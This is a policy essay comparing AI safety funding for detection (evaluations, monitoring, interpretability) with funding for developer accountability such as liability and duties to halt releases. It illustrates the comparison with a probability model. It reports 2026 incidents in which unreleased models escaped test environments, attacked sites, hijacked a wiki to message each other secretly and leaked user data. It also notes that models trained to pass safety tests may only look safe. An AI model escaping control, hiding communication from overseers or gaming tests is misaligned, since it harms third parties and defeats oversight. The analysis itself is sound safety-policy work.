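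He attributes the overall pattern of funding to uncertainty. Open Philanthropy was unsure how large the risks were, which mattered most, and what would reduce them, so it spent most of its money on training people and on basic knowledge rather than on advocating particular measures. This policy is reasonable when nobody knows which measures work, and it favours detection because evaluations produce knowledge. It does less to explain a lack of research on liability, which would also produce knowledge.

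The main donor's politics also affect grants. Muehlhauser said that Good Ventures did not think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. One critic in the same discussion estimated that Good Ventures supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser denied this, particularly for his own team, and said that he had found other donors for good conservative projects but that there were too few such projects. Even if the share is lower than the critic estimated, the preferences of the couple behind Good Ventures could restrict a good deal of policy work without any pressure from a developer.

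Legal limits also discourage charities from supporting campaigns. American private foundations generally cannot earmark grants for lobbying, but they can fund research on what a law should contain. If these limits were the main cause of the allocation, there would be few campaigns for a duty to pay but plenty of charity-funded research on how to design one.

### Skills, beliefs and tractability

Researchers may study detection because they know how to do it. Someone with a doctorate in machine learning can write a benchmark in a few months and publish it at a conference, but would need years of training to write a useful article about negligence law. The three Google DeepMind researchers who examined deception detectors, for example, were applying skills they already had.

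Beliefs about where danger comes from could have the same effect as commercial interests. Someone who thinks the model itself is the source of risk will look inside it or test it, while someone who thinks the risk comes from how a company behaves will look at the company. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* describes companies that study models in isolation and publish accounts of risk that focus on malicious users and mostly ignore harm from the companies' own pursuit of profit. Strauss and his co-workers blame this pattern mainly on commercial incentives, since research on a product's harms could reduce its sales or bring on regulation, but also on closed data. Yet sincere belief and self-interest would lead a company's researchers to much the same topics.

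Muehlhauser's own view of safety is similar in one respect. He once listed 17 layers of protection that a high-stakes AI project might use, including monitoring, background checks on staff and automatic fail-safes. The list includes policies on whistleblowing, but not liability or an outsider's power to refuse a release. But he was listing what a project could do for itself, and he has said elsewhere that outside rules are needed.

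Experts may also think that evaluations give good value for money. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work from one to five on importance and tractability. An area was important if solving it would greatly reduce the risk of more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. It was tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress. Each area's score was the product of its two average ratings.

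| Area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Evaluations of deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
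| Evaluations of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Six of the ten highest-scoring areas were about improving evaluations of dangerous capabilities, but the result is fragile. If one of the three people who rated the importance of the top area had given it a three instead of a five, its score would have fallen to about 18.4, below all the others in the table. Only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and O'Brien and colleagues describe their results as directional. They also encouraged people to rate only areas they knew well, so the people rating evaluation areas were largely specialists in evaluation.

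Because the survey also deliberately excluded policy and governance, its results can show that experts preferred evaluations to other technical work, but not that they preferred them to liability. Even if it had included policy, its definition of tractability would be a poor fit for laws, since a $10 million campaign for one might achieve nothing for two years and then change the conduct of every developer in a state.

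### Telling the explanations apart

Evaluations would probably receive a lot of money under any of these explanations, so their funding is weak evidence for one over another. The table shows where the explanations differ.

| Explanation | What one would expect if it were the main cause |
|---|---|
| Developers' influence | Funders and researchers independent of developers choose accountability much more often |
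| Too few grantmakers and ready projects | Benchmarks lose their lead as teams grow, and willing donors struggle to find accountability projects |
| Legal limits on charities | Few campaigns, but plenty of research on duties to stop and pay |
| Funders' uncertainty | Training and research come before advocacy, on every subject |
| Researchers' skills and tastes | Universities and companies neglect accountability to a similar degree |
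| Belief that the model is the source of risk | Funders who worry about companies' conduct choose accountability, and those who worry about models do not |
| Tractability | Evaluations do better than interpretability |

Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations, is a useful test because its members openly distrust developers. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) describes their aim as reducing developers' control over how AI evolves. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, the pledge covers five years, so it averages $100 million a year.

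In May 2026 the coalition gave its first pooled grants, totalling $8 million, to 12 organisations. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* states the purpose of each. Four of the ten grants of $500,000 are for holding the industry to account, repairing harm or working on legislation and regulation. Another supports journalists who report on AI. None is described as paying for evaluations or interpretability.

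Independence from developers could explain why these foundations fund accountability, but their beliefs could explain it equally well. The foundations focus mainly on workers, civil rights, education and journalism, and none of the grants is plainly about misaligned AI. If a company uses AI to replace its staff, people can already see the danger, and a new test would add little.

Two of the foundations behind the AI Safety Fund also support work that is much less comfortable for developers. The Packard Foundation belongs to Humanity AI, and the McGovern Foundation helped to pay for *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, which criticises what companies choose to study. These foundations fund evaluations jointly with companies and more critical projects without them, so they don't seem afraid of offending developers. The companies probably restrict what a joint fund will support, but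 a donor can easily avoid that restriction by giving elsewhere.

Tallinn's grants are better evidence on the role of misalignment, because he worries about it and still seems to have given more to accountability than to detection in 2025. Concern about misaligned AI therefore doesn't always lead donors to favour detection. But none of his large grants went to work on developers' liability, although he wanted to support it and funds political groups that many foundations would avoid. A shortage of suitable organisations explains that gap better than pressure from developers or limits on charities, unless his recommenders preferred other projects.

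Funders may be partly responsible for the shortage. Young lawyers are unlikely to start a group on AI liability if they have never seen one receive a grant, and grantmakers who wait for applications will then conclude that nobody is interested. Muehlhauser expects most of the new staff time on his team to go to planning and to "active grantmaking", in which grantmakers identify a gap and recruit someone to fill it. He says this takes much more time than responding to applications. If accountability groups multiply once he has the staff, that will be good evidence that staffing was the problem.

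The staffing explanation also fits benchmarks losing their lead as Coefficient Giving grew. But the technical money moved to alignment and control instead of accountability. Staffing therefore explains the popularity of benchmarks in 2024 better than it explains why so little identifiable money goes to developers' duties to stop and pay.

The political explanation fits universities least well. If company interests were the main reason for neglecting accountability, academics would do far more accountability research than company researchers. But in machine learning, at least, papers on disclosure and auditing are about equally rare in both groups. The comparison isn't perfect, because many academics rely on companies for data, computing power or later jobs. Still, the evidence fits the skills explanation better, especially since governance research is much more common at ethics conferences,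 where more people have the training for it.

Tractability explains grants better than it explains company research. Respondents to O'Brien and colleagues' survey rated some of the deeper work on understanding models as very important but hard to advance with $10 million over two years. The AI Safety Fund gave nothing to interpretability, in line with that judgement, and Open Philanthropy concentrated on benchmarks in 2024. Companies, by contrast, published more on interpretability than on evaluations, probably because they can take on longer projects. They also hope to gain products and recruits, so commercial interest partly explains which kind of detection they choose.

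For grants as a whole, the political explanation is the weakest of the main explanations. Most private money for evaluations came from donors who don't need developers' approval and who had several ordinary reasons to prefer tests. Their ties to companies could still matter in ways that grant lists don't show. For instance, an organisation that expects a refusal may never apply, and evidence of that would have to come from people who decided not to apply.

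The political explanation is much stronger for legislation. Legislators in California and New York wrote a duty to stop and voted for it, so a shortage of projects or legal skill can't explain why it was later dropped. Developers and their investors had lobbied against the duty, and Anthropic, at least, was willing to endorse the rules that survived. The governors may have had their own reasons, including fear that AI companies would leave the state, but the ability to leave also gives companies influence.

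## The case for funding detection first

Lobbying by developers probably helped keep a duty to stop out of state law, but the current division of money and policy could still be right. People who want developers held accountable may have good reasons to fund detection first. They can argue that rules need measurements, that lawmakers respond to evidence, that detection's lead looks larger in budgets than it is, and that badly designed penalties discourage companies from looking for danger.

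### Rules that need measurements

A law that requires developers to stop must specify when that duty applies. If it banned the release of any system with more than an 8% chance of being dangerous, someone would have to estimate that chance by a method a court would accept.

There is no agreed method yet for assessing large-scale risks from AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, points out that the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments developers made at a 2024 summit in Seoul all call for such assessments but mostly don't specify how to do them. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and experts disagree on what they are.

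This would matter in court. In an earlier example, the same clean test result left the chance of a dangerous skill at about 1% or about 16%, depending on how often a model with the skill would fail the test. If the legal limit were 8%, the release would be lawful under the first assumption and unlawful under the second. Jackson and colleagues warn that when data are scarce, small changes in assumptions can greatly change the estimated risk.

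Nuclear engineers have better methods for estimating the risk of an accident. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the estimates. This works when engineers can list the ways a machine might fail. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose AI model, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check the estimates against.

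Funding evaluations now could therefore produce the test that triggers a future duty to stop. It could also make that duty easier to pass, because legislators who lack a workable test have to create an agency and trust it to invent one. This is the best defence of funding detection first, because accountability is still the goal.

But regulators can act without good measurements. The United States licensed commercial reactors in the 1950s, long before the Reactor Safety Study, using cautious engineering rules. Barnett and Thiergart would likewise require a developer to stop when it cannot justify its tests, so poor measurement would count against the developer.

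Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, distinguish rules about what developers may do with their systems from process regulation, which covers how developers go about it. They accept that poor understanding can be a reason to postpone the first kind of rule, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process regulation, because such rules produce evidence. If a law makes developers register every model above a certain training cost, a badly chosen threshold would at worst cause some unnecessary paperwork.

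Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for AI regulation, most of which would require finding or reporting information about risks, for example through outside risk assessments and incident reports. They partly agree with the defenders of detection, but they want the law to require it. Only a few of their goals affect a developer that already knows about a danger. One would let courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of other developers. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed gave courts this power.

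Liability is a better counterexample, because a court can award damages after an accident without knowing how likely the accident was. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers the case for liability particularly strong for extreme risks, where uncertainty and undeveloped best practice make detailed rules hard to write. The case is also strong when the victims are third parties, who had no chance to negotiate terms with the developer. The uncertainty that makes it hard to write rules for when developers must stop is therefore a reason to make them liable for harm. But a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so liability could not fully compensate the victims of a large enough catastrophe.

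The need for measurements is a good reason to fund evaluations before campaigning for a numerical limit on risk, but not to neglect liability. But laws take a long time to pass and enforce, so waiting has a drawback. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the AI Office could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. If campaigners wait until the measurements are ready, the law may not be enforceable for another five years.

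### Evidence and lawmakers

Detection could also lead to accountability by persuading people that the danger is real. Barnett and Thiergart, who are sceptical of what evaluations can prove, still think the results give people a shared reference point in debates about regulation and can help build support for restrictions.

Legislators need help from detection research. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how their models did on internal tests, while outsiders often do not. A legislator who has only the company's account will find it hard to argue for a costly rule.

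In 2026 many more people began to call for slower AI development. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* links these calls to a series of incidents in which unreleased models escaped from test environments. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, took over a German wiki to exchange messages secretly, and leaked 53 ChatGPT users' images. Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies during testing in May.

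These incidents show that evidence of danger can change opinion, but the evidence was actual harm, not a benchmark score. One critic of evaluations had predicted that demonstrations, new products and near-disasters would prompt more action than tests. Still, detection work brought some of the incidents to light. Anthropic, for instance, found its first three cases by reviewing its own evaluation runs. Donors who want to persuade lawmakers may do better to pay for monitoring and incident investigations than for another benchmark.

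Test results also persuade less when people start from different theories. If a model fails a hacking test, someone who thinks models cannot hide their abilities will be reassured, but someone who thinks they can will learn very little, and more accurate scoring will not settle their disagreement.

The most serious objection, made by Casper and colleagues, is that opponents of regulation can use the demand for evidence to delay it. Companies did this over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, paying for biased research and arguing that the science was too uncertain to justify action. In 2024 several members of Congress opposed SB 1047, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Governor Newsom, in his veto, asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

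Casper and colleagues found that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article, did not list some business connections of five of its 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta. The article later added a general note that some affiliations were missing. Casper and colleagues do not claim that everyone who asks for evidence is acting for industry.

They also argue that the available evidence is biased towards making AI look safe, because researchers study what is easy to measure and companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record was one reason engineers neglected safety warnings.

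Scientists, by contrast, predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it. This is a reason not to wait for proof, but it also shows the value of paying people to look.

The case for funding detection first depends more on how lawmakers respond to incidents than on how the public does. So far the incidents of 2026 have led to investigations, a voluntary accord and proposals for more disclosure, but not to an American law that lets a regulator stop a release. A few months is too short to judge whether one will follow.

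### What a law costs

Comparing budgets may overstate how far detection is ahead of accountability. A testing programme needs researchers, computing power and access to models every year, while a legislature can change the liability rules with one vote. Even if both were fully funded, detection would probably receive far more money.

Detection could be underfunded even if it received most AI safety spending. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), which models what tests can reveal about an AI's abilities, argues that knowledge of future dangers is very valuable when companies are spending so much to extend those abilities, and that very little money goes to testing for these dangers. The four public testing institutes together cost roughly 1% of what Anthropic spent in 2025.

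The claim that laws are cheap is less convincing when campaigners for a strict AI law have to compete with groups as rich as Leading the Future. A law also needs officials to enforce it. Accountability is also rare in machine-learning research, where cost matters less.

If accountability work is cheap, the gap should be easy to close. Ten million dollars, 1% of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026, would pay 20 lawyers $250,000 a year for two years to draft and defend rules on AI liability. Low cost is a good reason to give accountability a small share of the money, but it makes a lack of projects harder to excuse.

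### Penalties that discourage looking

Accountability can also reduce detection. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) makes the classic argument about chemicals. To sue over a disease that appears years after exposure, a victim needs research showing that the product causes it, and the manufacturer is in the best position to do that research. If it does none, nobody else is likely to, and it can generally avoid liability. If it does the research and finds a danger, it has produced evidence for lawsuits against itself. Wagner therefore thought it rational for manufacturers to "choose ignorance", and reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals on the market.

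The invented company shows how this could work with AI. At a 5% chance of misalignment, its managers would pay up to 23 for a perfect test. Now suppose the company has already sold an earlier version of the agent, which has the same flaw if the new one does, and that the victims of the old version cannot prove what harmed them. If a test reveals the flaw, their lawyers can demand the result in court, and the company will have to pay 600. With a 5% chance of this happening, the test costs the company 30 on average. That is more than 23, so the managers prefer not to run it.

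The problem disappears if the victims can collect the 600 without the test result. The company then owes the money whether or not it runs the test, so the test is worth 23 again.

Companies have practical reasons to avoid recording or sharing safety concerns. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible design flaw may later implicate the company. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a case over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, as an example of a company losing partly because of what its staff had written about a risk. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) lists legal liability and reputational damage among the reasons AI developers may hesitate to share safety information.

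Regulation, like lawsuits, can discourage companies from looking for harm. Wagner (2004) argues in *Commons Ignorance* that environmental laws fail to make companies assess the harm they might do, and then impose extra regulation on those that do assess it. SB 53 carries some of this risk, because a company whose framework calls for a delay after a bad test result can avoid some delays by testing less thoroughly.

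Two 1992 papers, Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* and one he wrote with Kaplow, showed that strict liability leads companies to learn as much about their risks as society would want, according to Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014). If companies pay only when they have been careless, whether they learn that much depends on how courts define carelessness.

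The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Bajtelsmit and Thistle's version of the model assumes that courts work perfectly and that the company can always afford the damages. In Wagner's account, manufacturers escape liability because victims cannot prove what caused their harm.

Insurance complicates the economists' result. A company that does not know whether its product is dangerous can buy insurance at an average price. If it investigates, it will pay either less or a good deal more, and a cautious company may prefer the certainty of the average price. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a company can then be better off not knowing, even under strict liability. Their analysis does not apply to penalties that nobody can insure against, such as an order to withdraw a model.

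Testing can also protect a company from liability. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that under current American law, an AI developer is generally liable only if it neglected a well-established precaution that would have prevented the injury. A developer that ran all the standard evaluations is unlikely to be liable if a user breaks the model's safeguards and misuses it. This rule encourages companies to run standard tests but gives them little reason to invent a new test for misalignment, which might reveal problems and would not strengthen their legal defence.

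Wagner's argument may fit AI less well than chemicals. She noted that it might not hold for harms that appear immediately or that people can trace to one product, and investigators traced the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents. But an agent that gave slightly biased financial advice for years would be more like the toxic products she wrote about, because few customers would ever know why they had lost money.

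Even where the argument holds, it is not a reason to leave developers alone. Wagner wanted to reform the law, and criticised courts for putting the whole burden of research on victims instead of making manufacturers responsible for basic testing. Lin's *Deciphering the chemical soup* also describes the failure to test chemicals as a rational response to markets, liability rules and regulation, and proposes using public nuisance law to compel testing.

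Experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested a gentler remedy, a safe harbour to protect companies that disclose a risk before fixing it. They also pointed to NASA's aviation safety reporting system, a neutral body set up because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators. In the example above, a safe harbour that capped the bill at 400 would lower the average cost of testing to 20, and the managers would run any test costing less than 3.

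A safe harbour also weakens developers' duty to pay damages, so its limits matter. *Liability for Misuse of Models* discusses a proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball that would protect developers from some lawsuits but not from those over loss of control. If an OpenAI model escaped from a test and started defrauding people, Ball thinks OpenAI could and probably should be liable. Developers would then still be penalised when misalignment does harm, but they would also still have a reason not to look for it. Balancing the penalty against that disincentive requires detailed legal research on AI liability.

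### Comparing the routes

A simple formula helps to show when detection deserves priority. Both the formula and its numbers were invented for this comparison.

Let *p* be the real chance that a system is misaligned, whatever the managers believe. Let *d* be the chance that tests detect the misalignment, *u* the chance that managers discount the finding, and *a* the chance that they accept a risk they believe in. Assume that managers release every misaligned system that the tests miss. The routes then contribute these chances of a bad release:

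- Undetected: *p*(1 − *d*)
- Discounted: *pdu*
- Accepted: *pd*(1 − *u*)*a*

Suppose *p* is 0.1, *d* is 0.4, and *u* and *a* are both 0.3. The table shows what happens when one of these improves by ten percentage points, first with *d* at 0.4 and then with *d* at 0.8.

| Case | Undetected | Discounted | Accepted | Total | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0.4 | 0.0600 | 0.0120 | 0.0084 | 0.0804 | |
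| Ten points more detection | 0.0500 | 0.0150 | 0.0105 | 0.0755 | 0.0049 |
| Ten points less discounting | 0.0600 | 0.0080 | 0.0096 | 0.0776 | 0.0028 |
| Ten points less acceptance | 0.0600 | 0.0120 | 0.0056 | 0.0776 | 0.0028 |
| *d* = 0.8 | 0.0200 | 0.0240 | 0.0168 | 0.0608 | |
| Ten points more detection | 0.0100 | 0.0270 | 0.0189 | 0.0559 | 0.0049 |
| Ten points less discounting | 0.0200 | 0.0160 | 0.0192 | 0.0552 | 0.0056 |
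| Ten points less acceptance | 0.0200 | 0.0240 | 0.0112 | 0.0552 | 0.0056 |

Better detection helps most when tests catch 40% of misaligned systems and least when they catch 80%. In both cases, managers discount or accept some of the dangers that the extra tests reveal, which eliminates about half the benefit.

The general rule comes from adding up the three routes, which gives

total = *p*[1 − *d*(1 − *u*)(1 − *a*)].

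A misaligned system stays off the market only if tests detect the problem, managers believe the result and they act on it. The chance of all three is *d*(1 − *u*)(1 − *a*), where *d* is the chance of detection, *u* is the chance that managers discount the result and *a* is the chance that they believe it but accept the risk. Raising *d* by a small amount *x* increases the chance of all three by *x*(1 − *u*)(1 − *a*), while lowering *u* by *x* increases it by *xd*(1 − *a*). Improving detection therefore helps more than reducing discounting when *d* is below 1 − *u*. Likewise, it helps more than reducing acceptance when *d* is below 1 − *a*.

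When *u* and *a* are both 0.3, the break-even point is *d* = 0.7. The probability of misalignment cancels out, so people who disagree about it can still agree on where to spend the next dollar.

An outsider usually cannot tell a discounted release from an accepted one, but can combine the two instead. Let *h* be the share of detected cases in which managers hold the system back, for whatever reason. In the example, *h* is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. When *d* is 0.4, raising *h* by ten points would lower the total by 0.0040. Raising *d* by ten points lowers the total more than raising *h* by ten points only while *d* is below 0.49.

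This version is less favourable to detection, and it fits many accountability policies better. An outsider with the power to refuse a release could overrule both managers who disbelieve a test and managers who gamble. If this power cut *u* and *a* by ten points each, it would raise *h* to 0.64 and lower the total by 0.0060, more than a ten-point gain in detection would.

### What the formula leaves out

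Improving detection by ten points may cost more than improving anything else by ten points. If it cost $50 million, and reducing discounting by ten points cost $20 million, each $10 million spent on detection would lower the total by about 0.0010, while the same amount spent on reducing discounting would lower it by about 0.0014, even with *d* at 0.4. Nobody has good estimates of these costs. Barnett and Thiergart think some limits of detection will remain however thorough the testing is, so detection probably becomes more expensive as it improves.

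The formula also ignores false alarms. If 20 of 200 systems are misaligned, tests with *d* at 0.4 catch eight of them. If the tests also wrongly flag 5% of the 180 aligned systems, nine of the 17 alarms are false. Managers could then reasonably discount a warning, and a strict duty to stop would delay more aligned systems than misaligned ones. Tests with fewer false alarms would make warnings easier to believe, so detection work can lower *u* as well as raise *d*.

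Better evidence could have the same effect. If detection rose by ten points and the clearer results lowered *u* by five, the total would drop by about 0.0067 instead of 0.0049. But new tests may find subtler problems, which are easier to explain away. If managers discounted 60% of the extra findings, the total would drop by only 0.0028, the same as with ten points less discounting.

Testing may also have side effects. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) warned in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that widely available safety tests could produce models that only look safe, especially if developers train models to pass them. Such models would be harder to catch, and a ten-point fall in *d* would raise the total by 0.0049. Managers who trust a clean test result may also launch sooner or give the system more power.

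Liability can raise or lower *d*. Suppose a new penalty cuts *a* by ten points. If it also makes companies test more and raises *d* by ten points, the total falls by 0.0084. If it makes them afraid to test, a five-point drop in *d* cancels the benefit, and any larger drop leaves the public worse off.

Some rules could reduce the undetected route without detecting any misaligned systems. If regulators required developers to justify their tests, and this held back one in ten of the misaligned systems that the tests had missed, the total would fall by 0.0060. Such a rule might also hold back many aligned systems.

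Finally, the formula treats every bad release as equally harmful, although managers who knowingly accept a risk may add some monitoring. It also holds *p* fixed. Alignment research that halved *p* would halve the total, so the next dollar may be better spent there than on detection or accountability.

### Which beliefs support the present allocation

People disagree about the values of *d*, *u* and *a*, and no published figure settles them. The success rates in the AuditBench experiments come from planted flaws, so they are weak evidence about a system that hides its aims on purpose. The evidence on *h* is also thin. OpenAI held back one model in 2026 after worrying tests but released another with its highest hacking rating.

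The present allocation makes sense if tests miss most misaligned systems, more money would fix this, and developers usually hold back systems they know to be misaligned. The case is stronger if evidence will persuade legislators before a serious accident does, and if early penalties would make companies secretive.

Someone who thinks managers explain away or override most warnings should want more accountability, even if tests are poor. If *d* is 0.4 and *h* is only 0.2, raising *d* by ten points would lower the total by 0.0020, while raising *h* by ten points would lower it by 0.0040. The Anthropic and OpenAI employees who told a reporter that unreleased models were too unsafe seem to hold this view. Someone pessimistic about testing should reach a similar conclusion for a different reason, because a low *d* is a reason to fund detection only if money can raise it.

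Putting detection first also justifies less of the present spending than it might seem to, because *d* is the chance of detecting misalignment, and much of the money for evaluations has gone to measuring skills such as hacking or biology. Those tests help show how much harm a misaligned system could do, but they raise *d* very little. A funder who puts *d* at 0.4 and *h* at 0.49 should fund monitoring inside companies, research on deception, and studies of how models behave when nobody prompts them to misbehave. If that work raised *d* to 0.5, the funder should then turn to accountability.
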